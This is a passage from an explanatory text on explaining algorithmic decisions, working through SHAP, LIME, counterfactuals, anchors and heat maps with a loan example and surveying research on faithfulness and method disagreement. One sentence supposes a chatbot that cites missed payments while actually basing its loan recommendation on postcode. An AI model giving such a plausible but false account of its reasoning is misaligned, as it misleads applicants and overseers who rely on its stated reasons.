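People cannot always explain their own decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, pointed out that human judgement relies on intuition, personal impressions and hunches. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from the factors that influenced them. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's missed payments when the applicant's accent made the difference. If explicability forbids decisions that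 people cannot accurately explain, it rules out much of ordinary medicine and banking, but exempting people seems to hold machines to a higher standard for no good reason.

Zerilli and colleagues thought people should still ask for explanations of AI, but of the kind they ask of each other, which give practical reasons rather than a complete account of the mechanism.

Uwe Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*, replied that people, unlike machines, usually try to live up to the reasons they give. If the loan officer has said that two missed payments are too many, she will feel pressure to refuse the next applicant with two, and colleagues can hold her to it. Her explanation becomes more accurate because she adapts her behaviour to it. But a chart that a separate program draws to explain a network has no effect on the network's next decision. Readers used to human explanations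 may assume that it does, and so trust the chart too much.

The contrast is a little weaker for chatbots, because the reasons a chatbot writes become part of the text it works from and can influence the rest of that conversation. Those reasons do not normally carry over to its decision about the next applicant. People are also inconsistent, and Peters claims only that giving reasons often regulates their behaviour.

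Another reply is that outsiders can explain human decisions even when the decision-maker cannot. Doctors absorb the norms of their profession during training, and anyone can study those norms. A doctor may be unable to say why she admitted a patient with asthma, but a colleague can explain the decision or find the reason in a textbook. A network fitted to past records did not learn its behaviour this way, so knowing the profession's norms is little help in predicting what the network will do.

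Studying the setting in which people make decisions explains their general practice better than their single decisions. Knowing a hospital's norms, for example, does not reveal why a particular doctor sent a particular patient home. Outsiders can also examine the human choices behind a model, such as its data, the outcome it predicts and the threshold. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher with access can give a model thousands of invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A loan officer would soon notice the pattern or tire of the task.

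Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) accept that there is a double standard and argue that it is sometimes justified. One plausible reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she sees, but a faulty model can make the same mistake about every applicant in the country.

Loomis had grounds for complaint even by the standard of explanation we expect from people. Nobody could look inside Judge Horne's mind, but he gave his reasons at the hearing, and a higher court could examine them. It could not examine the formula behind the scores.

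## How is an explanation of a decision produced?

If a lender uses a model that people can't read, someone has to work out the reasons for refusing a loan afterwards, usually by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Researchers have developed several methods for this, which can explain the same refusal differently even when each works as intended, because they measure different things.

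### One refusal and seven invented applicants

Suppose a neural network predicts the risk that a loan applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 40 per cent. One applicant has three features that count against him: a low income (L), a missed payment (M) and a short time in his job (J). His predicted risk is 55 per cent, so the lender turns him down. To find out why, an analyst runs the network on seven invented applicants who lack one or more of these features but otherwise match him.

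| Drawbacks | Predicted risk (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Approve |
| L | 20 | Approve |
| M | 25 | Approve |
| J | 15 | Approve |
| L and M | 50 | Refuse |
| L and J | 25 | Approve |
| M and J | 30 | Approve |
| L, M and J | 55 | Refuse |

A short time in the job adds 5 points to the risk in every case, but the effects of the other two features depend on each other. A missed payment adds 15 points for someone with a good income (from 10 to 25) and 30 points for someone with a low one (from 20 to 50). A low income adds 10 points without a missed payment and 25 points with one. Statisticians call this an interaction. The network adds an extra 15 points only when a missed payment and a low income occur together, and most of the differences between the methods come from how they treat those 15 points.

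Analysts can rarely draw up a complete table like this, because the number of rows doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature. A table for 20 features would require more than a million predictions, and one for 30 features more than a billion. Most methods therefore use only a sample of the rows.

### SHAP: sharing out the risk

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a method of feature attribution that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In the loan example, the participants are the three drawbacks, and the proceeds are the 45-point difference between the applicant's 55 per cent and the 10 per cent of someone with none of them.

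The calculation starts at a risk of 10 per cent and adds the drawbacks one at a time, recording how much the risk rises at each step. The amount each drawback adds depends on the order. If low income comes before the missed payment, low income adds 10 points and the missed payment adds 30. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 15 and low income adds 25. Since there is no good reason to prefer one order, SHAP averages each drawback's contribution over all six orders.

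| Order | L adds | M adds | J adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, J | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| L, J, M | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| M, L, J | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| M, J, L | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| J, L, M | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| J, M, L | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 |

The three averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to exactly 45, which is 55 minus 10. A formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (f(S with i) − f(S))

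φ(i) is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and f is the predicted risk. S is a set of features other than i, s is its size, and the sum covers every such set, including the empty one. A whole number followed by an exclamation mark is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missed payment, the formula gives ⅓ × 15 + ⅙ × 30 + ⅙ × 15 + ⅓ × 30, or 22.5.

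Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 30 points lower, because the network gives 25 per cent for someone with only L and J. The resulting chart shows only 22.5 points for the missed payment because SHAP divides the 15-point interaction between the missed payment and low income equally. The missed payment gets its own 15 points plus 7.5, and low income gets its own 10 plus 7.5. Removing the missed payment would remove the whole interaction, so a reader of the chart might underestimate how much the risk would fall.

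The effects of removing each feature cannot serve as shares, because they add up to too much. Removing L lowers the risk by 25 points, removing M by 30 and removing J by 5. The total of 60 exceeds the 45 points to be explained because it includes the interaction twice. An accurate SHAP chart therefore shows the applicant how responsibility is divided, but he needs a different calculation to learn what would happen if one feature changed.

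Lundberg and Lee argued for this division by listing three properties that any set of shares should have. The shares must add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the case must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties, which is a strong reason to prefer them if the aim is to divide a prediction into shares. The proof does not show that such a division is useful to an applicant, and it applies only once someone has decided what "missing" means.

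Deciding how to treat a missing feature is difficult because a network trained on ten inputs cannot run with only nine. In the loan example, "missing" meant that the applicant did not have the drawback. SHAP normally treats a missing feature as unknown and uses the average prediction given the known features. To simplify the calculation, software often treats features as unrelated and fills the gap with values from other people's records. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

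It also changes the shares by moving the starting point from a person with no drawbacks to the average applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes, a fifth have missed a payment and two-fifths are new to their jobs, and that these features are unrelated. The average predicted risk is then 21.5 per cent, and the refused applicant's shares become 9.5 for low income, 21 for the missed payment and 3 for being new to his job. The share for low income almost halves because low incomes are so common that the average already includes much of their effect. Both sets of figures are correct Shapley values for the same refusal, so a chart of them means little to a reader who doesn't know which starting point was used.

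The computation needed for an exact result rises steeply with the number of features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast. One approximation tries a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Another, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of models made of decision trees, which are popular with banks.

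### LIME: a simple formula for nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They accepted that a formula simple enough to read could not imitate a complex model everywhere, but thought it might imitate the model for cases close to the one being explained. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

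LIME first describes the case in terms that a person can follow, such as whether income is low, even if the network itself uses dozens of figures. It then creates variations on the case by randomly switching some of these features off, and gets the network's prediction for each one. Next, it weights each variation by how close it is to the original. Finally, it fits a formula that adds up a number for each feature, choosing the numbers so that the formula comes as close as possible to the network's predictions, with errors on close variations counting most. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises:

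Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum covers all the variations z. The network's prediction is f(z), the simple formula's prediction is g(z), and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of features in the explanation. With a limit of two, the refused applicant would read about his income and his missed payment but not his time in the job.

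With only three features, an analyst can use the complete table instead of a random sample, but she still has to choose the weights. If she counts only the applicant and the three variations that differ from him in one feature, the risks to fit are 55 per cent for him, 30 without L, 25 without M and 50 without J. The resulting formula assigns 25 points to low income, 30 to the missed payment and 5 to the time in the job. These are the effects of removing each feature, which SHAP did not report. The formula matches all four cases exactly, but it gives an applicant with no drawbacks a risk of minus 5 per cent. This is acceptable in LIME because the formula only has to fit the chosen neighbourhood, and that applicant is outside it.

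If she counts all eight cases equally, the fit assigns 17.5 points to low income, 22.5 to the missed payment and 5 to the time in the job. The formula must now also fit people who have only one of the two interacting drawbacks, so the effect it gives each drawback lies between the smaller and larger ones. It is now wrong by 3.75 points in every case. For the refused applicant, it gives a risk of 51.25 per cent instead of 55.

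A compromise, in which each change from the original halves a variation's weight, gives 20 points for low income, 25 for the missed payment and 5 for the time in the job. The network and the applicant are the same in all three calculations, so the figures for low income (17.5, 20 and 25) differ only because of the choice of neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues set the neighbourhood's width with a number in the weighting formula. No fact about the loan determines what that number should be, and an applicant who receives the finished chart would not know that anyone had chosen it.

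Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. They proved that the same fitting procedure produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights, and named that version Kernel SHAP. With three features, it weights the six intermediate cases equally and requires the formula to be exactly right for the applicant and for someone with no drawbacks. The equal-weight LIME fit produced the same three shares because the features in this example interact only in pairs. If the network had added a further penalty for having all three drawbacks, the two results would have differed.

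Explanations also vary because of random sampling. When there are too many features to try every combination, two runs of LIME on the same refusal use different invented applicants and can return somewhat different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A larger sample reduces the variation but takes longer. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

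LIME can also explain decisions about text by deleting words instead of switching off features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right 94 per cent of the time on messages it had not seen. As with the pneumonia model, this accuracy did not reveal the problem, which LIME did: the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

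They also described cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even for inputs very similar to the case being explained, no simple formula will describe it well. The terms used in the explanation can also be unsuitable. For example, a network that identifies old photographs by their brown tint may not depend on any one patch of the picture, so a list of patches cannot explain its decision.

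### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

A loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to a refusal than about what would have got him the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling applicants what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and says that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. This explanation does not require the bank to reveal how the model works or the applicant to understand it.

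The table shows that the refused applicant's risk would have been 30 per cent without the low income and 25 per cent without the missed payment, so either change alone would have reversed the decision. A longer time in the job would have lowered his risk only to 50 per cent. The lender could therefore give him two counterfactual explanations: "You would have got the loan if your income had not been low" and "You would have got the loan if you had not missed a payment".

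When features can take many values, software has to search for the answer. Wachter and colleagues look for the invented applicant x′ that minimises:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's prediction for the invented applicant, and y′ is the desired prediction, such as 40 per cent. The first term is large when the prediction is far from that target, and d is large when the invented applicant is very different from the real one. The software repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which increase the penalty for missing the target, until the prediction is close enough. This is the reverse of training, in which an algorithm keeps the applicants fixed and adjusts the model's weights.

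The search has to compare unlike changes, such as an extra £4,000 of income and one fewer missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. Suppose this is £8,000 for income and one payment for missed payments. The extra income then has a distance of 0.5 and the one fewer missed payment a distance of 1, so if either change would get him the loan, the search returns the extra income. The search adds the distances of separate changes, which favours explanations that alter few features.

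This measure divides by the median absolute deviation, so it is undefined when that deviation is zero. In the loan example, this happens if the lender records missed payments only as yes or no and most applicants have never missed one. The analyst must then choose another scale, and her choice can determine which explanation the applicant receives. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something they cannot change.

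The method was tested on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a poorly chosen distance measure, it produced nonsensical explanations, in which one student's earlier grade average would have had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4 and some students' race became a fraction. The explanations became readable after the distance measure was improved and race was limited to the two values in the data. For example, one black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored 33.5 and been white.

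That explanation is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual describes only some of the ways to change a decision, so an explanation that does not mention race is not evidence that the prediction did not depend on it.

Counterfactuals also depend on the lender's threshold, which has no effect on SHAP or LIME when they explain the predicted risk. If the lender refused everyone above 28 per cent, only removing the missed payment would reverse the decision, since removing the low income would still leave the risk at 30 per cent. If it refused only those above 52 per cent, a longer time in the job would be enough on its own. Time in the job has by far the smallest share in every attribution, but it could decide the outcome for someone close to the threshold.

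Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not model cause and effect. Their method changes income and keeps everything else the same, even though a person may need a new job to earn more. This makes the search easier and is suitable for describing the model, but a statement about the model's inputs can easily sound like practical advice, even if an applicant could not follow it.

### Anchors and heat maps

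Two years after LIME, its developers proposed another kind of explanation, called an anchor. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to produce the same decision almost every time, whatever the values of the other features. Software builds one by adding conditions and testing each set on many variations of the case. For the refused applicant, the anchor is "low income and a missed payment". The counterfactuals showed that he would have got the loan if either condition had been absent. The anchor adds that when both are present, the lender refuses the loan however long he has been in his job.

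An anchor does not show amounts, so it would be the same if the risk were 41 per cent instead of 55, even though a small improvement might then get him the loan. But it is the only one of these explanations that shows explicitly that income and the missed payment matter in combination. SHAP obscures this by dividing the effect of their interaction between the two.

Heat maps are the usual way to explain decisions about images. Suppose the applicant wants a mortgage, and a network examines photographs of the house for signs of damp. The simplest heat map, a saliency map, highlights the pixels where a tiny change in brightness would most affect the network's score for damp. This is similar to the LIME fit that used only the closest variations, but with many more features and much smaller changes.

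Maps of single pixels tend to be speckled and hard to read. A popular alternative called Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers, where groups of units respond to patterns such as textures or shapes and record roughly where they occur. It calculates how strongly the score for damp depends on each pattern, then combines the maps of where the patterns occur, weighting each by that strength. It discards anything that counted against damp and stretches the result to fit the photograph, which produces a smoother but blurrier map.

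In either case, the surveyor sees where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on the bedroom wall could mean that the network found a stain, or that it reacted to a brown wallpaper common in damp houses. A person has to interpret the patch, and people are likely to see the reason they expect.

### What banks and regulators use

SHAP is well established in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81 per cent of firms using AI applied some method of explanation, and more than half used at least three. The most common method was feature importance, a global ranking of the features, at 72 per cent, followed by SHAP at 64 per cent. These figures cover all uses of AI, including fraud detection and internal administration, so they do not show how many refused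 borrowers received an explanation. Firms may well use SHAP mainly to check their own models.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The advice suggests that supervisors could allow complex AI systems if insurers also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

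Regulators are also developing their own tools. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Hong Kong and British financial regulators on a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently. BIS's *Project Noor* described the work as still under way in August 2025. Such a tool could make regulators less dependent on the explanations banks choose to produce.

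Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat counterfactuals, LIME and anchors as the standard methods for explaining a refused loan. They stress that all three describe how the model treats cases similar to the applicant's, but do not show whether its decision was correct.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) calls LIME and SHAP the most common methods in practice, but considers them too expensive for some newer systems. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra predictions to explain one decision and LIME needs 5,000. This is trivial for a small loan model on a bank's own computer, but not for a large language model that charges for each request. The paper's own method, still at the research stage, learns from decisions the system has already made. It estimates how much knowing one feature of a case should change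 an observer's guess about the output.

This can differ from the effect of altering the feature. In one example, a model put a 30-year-old's risk of diabetes at 23.5 per cent. SHAP showed her age raising the prediction, while the new method showed it lowering the prediction. SHAP's usual calculation changes the age and leaves the rest alone, whereas an observer who learns someone's age also learns about whatever tends to go with it. Both charts could be right, but a patient who saw only one would not know whether it showed the effect of changing her age or of learning it.

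### A points table that needs no separate explanation

The lender could avoid most of these choices by using an interpretable model, such as a table of points that anyone can add up. The total is the predicted risk, and the lender still refuses anyone with a total above 40. The simple version below treats each feature separately, and the other version has one extra row.

| | Simple table | With an extra row |
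|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 5 | 10 |
| Low income | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 25 | 15 |
| Short time in job | 5 | 5 |
| Low income and missed payment together | – | 15 |

Under the simple table, the applicant gets 5 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 55 points, and the table itself is the explanation. Removing the missed payment lowers his total by 25 points. SHAP also attributes 25 points to it, as does LIME with any neighbourhood. The methods agree because the table contains no interactions, which they would handle differently.

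The simple table also makes the same decision as the network in all eight cases, but its risk estimates are less accurate. They match the network's only for applicants with both a low income and a missed payment, and are off by 5 points for everyone else. No table of this kind could match all eight predictions, because it must add the same number of points for a missed payment at every income, while the network adds either 15 or 30.

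These errors matter if the lender uses the predictions for anything else. If it set interest rates according to risk, someone whose only drawback was a low income would pay the rate for a 25 per cent risk when the network's estimate is 20. If it lowered the threshold to 28, the simple table would refuse people with only a missed payment, and people with both a low income and a short time in the job, because it gives both groups 30 points. The network's estimate for them is 25 per cent. A careless choice of points could do more damage. If the points for each drawback were its effect on its own in the network, the refused applicant would get 10 + 10 + 15 + 5, or 40 points, and the lender would approve a loan with a 55 per cent risk of default.

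The extra row restores the 15-point interaction and reproduces all eight predictions exactly, and the result is still easy to read. For this loan, the lender therefore does not have to choose between accuracy and a readable model. But 20 features form 190 pairs, and larger combinations may matter too, so someone has to find the few that are important and leave out the rest.

Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, has made a similar choice on a national scale. In March 2026 it introduced a score based on 12 criteria, down from about 250 pieces of data in the old one, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion, and people can add them up to get their score, which ranges from 100 to 999 (higher is better). SCHUFA's *payment disruption criteria* give 264 points to someone with no recorded payment default and 100 to someone who has just settled one, rising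 to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A default that has just been settled therefore lowers the score by 164 points whatever the person's other circumstances, as in the simple table.

The agency left out interactions on purpose. Before the launch, one of its managers told the technology news site heise online that applying for a single credit card had affected six factors, which then influenced one another. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reports that the agency planned to remove as many of these interactions as possible, leaving two or three factors at most. More recent data had made the new score better at predicting defaults, but the agency gave up that gain to make the score readable. It dropped the factors that were hard to explain and expected about the same accuracy as before.

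vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, describes people who could not tell why their scores had changed, even with a readable table. According to SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its older industry scores have adopted the new score. About half are expected to have done so by the end of 2026, and the transition period runs until the end of 2028. Until a company switches, the points its customers can look up in the table play no part in its decisions.

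## Does the explanation describe what the model did?

An explanation can convince an applicant and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

If the chatbot in the earlier loan example cited three missed payments but had based its recommendation on the applicant's postcode, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. LIME correctly showed that the model that sorted messages about atheism and Christianity relied on the word "Posting", even though that is an absurd reason. Anyone who judged the two explanations by whether they made sense would wrongly choose the chatbot's over LIME's.

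Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind to use in court, because a judge who believed it would act on a false account of how the model produced the risk score. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, so the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

Researchers can't look up a network's reasoning and compare it with the explanation, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary between tasks and models, and that validating them remains an open problem. The tests are generally better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

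### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, from output to input. After each step, they made a new heat map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

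Simple saliency maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as the network deteriorated. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative influences as it traces the score back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. People find a crisp outline of a bird persuasive because they recognise the bird, but the outline doesn't show how the network identified it.

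Integrated Gradients adds up a feature's influence as the input changes step by step from a blank image to the real one. The bird remained visible in its pictures after several of the model's layers had been randomized, but the pattern of which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it stopped resembling the original almost immediately. A person looking at the pictures could easily have missed this change.

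Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. If a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

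The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass too. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applies the check to data recorded over time. It also reports Yona and Greenfeld's (2021) finding that the result depends on the data, so researchers should not compare methods by this check alone.

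Researchers have since found the same weakness in many methods besides heat maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar results for AI, in which most popular methods for analysing networks produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the internal activity of a random language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones more accurately than chance, although the model had learned nothing about films.

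The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and trusting only what the analysis finds in the trained network beyond what it finds in the copy. This takes little extra work, and a bank could ask any supplier of explanation software to do it. But the paper also says that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and the comparison does not solve that problem.

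### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were troubled when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them thought the numbers were not comparable between methods, and differences in the numbers did not trouble them.

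The team then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in broadly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, who had 20 features each, and more still about news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank.

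The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP ranked regions of a picture almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). Two of the gradient methods, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were essentially unrelated.

Some disagreement is harmless, as when SHAP gave the refused applicant's missed payment 22.5 points and LIME gave it up to 30. Harm comes when someone reads either chart as "the reasons for the decision" without knowing what it measures.

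In another study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP 67 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and would have led them to reject the explanation that exposed the word "Posting".

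The paper reports that 86 per cent of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve conflicts between explanations or did not know how to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem at work and described what they did about it, so it is weak evidence about the profession. Only two of the 14 tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. People would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can miss the same thing.

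### What a SHAP share cannot reveal

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share a limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that it applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own effect. Both properties are usually seen as strengths.

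A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose three lenders predict default risk from income alone, and the comparison group is spread evenly over five incomes. The applicant earns £30,000.

| Income | Lender A's risk (%) | Lender B's risk (%) | Lender C's risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| £20,000 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
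| £40,000 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| £50,000 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| SHAP share for income | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its share to equal the applicant's risk minus the average. Lenders A and B therefore give income the same share, although earning £10,000 more would halve his risk with A and raise it with B. Lender C treats him exactly as A does at every income up to £40,000, yet it gives income a share of zero, and he would be wrong to conclude from this that his income did not matter.

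The theorem generalises this example under three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison group must include values outside the range he is asking about. For any chosen behaviour near the applicant, the models under consideration must also include one that behaves that way there and follows straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this last condition.

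Suppose someone uses only the feature's share to judge whether its effect near the applicant is rising or falling. Whatever rule they apply, the theorem gives:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance that the rule recognises a rising effect, and sensitivity is the chance that it recognises a falling one. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can do better on both at once.

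This statement is about worst cases, so it does not prove that SHAP misleads people about a typical bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In a family of simple one-feature models, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and nudged features up and down to find their true effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing, both on the direction of an effect and on whether the network was sensitive to the feature. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

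Mathematically, SHAP divides up a prediction and does not forecast the effect of a change, so a defender could say it was never meant to answer these questions. But people do use it to make such forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem does not apply to a simple points table, whose shares show the effect of each feature, or to features with only two values, such as the yes-or-no drawbacks in the earlier loan example. For other models, the remedy is to choose an exact question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. Lender C could enter an income of £40,000 and see the risk fall to 15 per cent. This takes the lender only a moment, but applicants usually have no way to do it themselves.

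### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models rather than explain black boxes. If a readable explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. A readable explanation of a model that needs one must therefore be wrong in some cases. If the explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether his case is in the other 10 per cent.

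An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on the wrong features. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which fitted a simple formula that included race. Age and criminal record correlate with race in such data, so the formula could give weight to race even if COMPAS used only those two factors. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's finding that black and white defendants had different false alarm rates, because that finding does not depend on the formula.

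She also listed practical problems that an explanation would not fix. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistyping each one, about 73 per cent of defendants would have at least one error in their forms.

Her alternative to COMPAS was a short list that a program called CORELS had found in the data:

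- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list was as accurate as COMPAS. Eric Loomis, with twelve arrests on file, would probably have met the third rule. The prediction would have been no more favorable to him, but he could have seen the reason for it and argued about whether it was a good one.

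Rudin had a general reason to expect that such lists exist. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model f for which:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small margin, such as one percentage point. If the set is large, it is likely to include a model that people can read. This is an argument about likelihood and does not guarantee that a readable model exists for any particular problem, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

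Krishna and colleagues provided some support for it, although that was not their aim. On their COMPAS data, a logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84 per cent accuracy, while two models made of many decision trees reached 82 and 83. On the German loan data, the logistic regression scored 74 per cent, the neural network 70 and the best model 75. The test covered only 200 loan applicants, so the gap between the logistic regression and the best model amounts to two people.

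One reply is that COMPAS is easy to match. By ProPublica's counts for defendants of all races, it was right about 65 per cent of the time, whereas predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. When an outcome depends largely on events that are not in the data, such as whether someone finds a job, a complex model can improve little on a simple one. The rule list therefore shows that simple models do well on problems of this kind, but not that they would do well on problems where complex models predict much better.

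Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far. It is true of explanations that imitate a whole model, but a counterfactual makes only one statement about one applicant, which the lender can check by running the model once. That statement can be true even though it may leave out a great deal.

Whether complex models are more accurate depends mostly on the kind of data. Krishna and colleagues note that they often are, and this is plainly true for images, sound and free text. No short list of rules can find a tumour in raw pixels or write a letter. Rudin limited her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income, age and earlier offences, though she thought that researchers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

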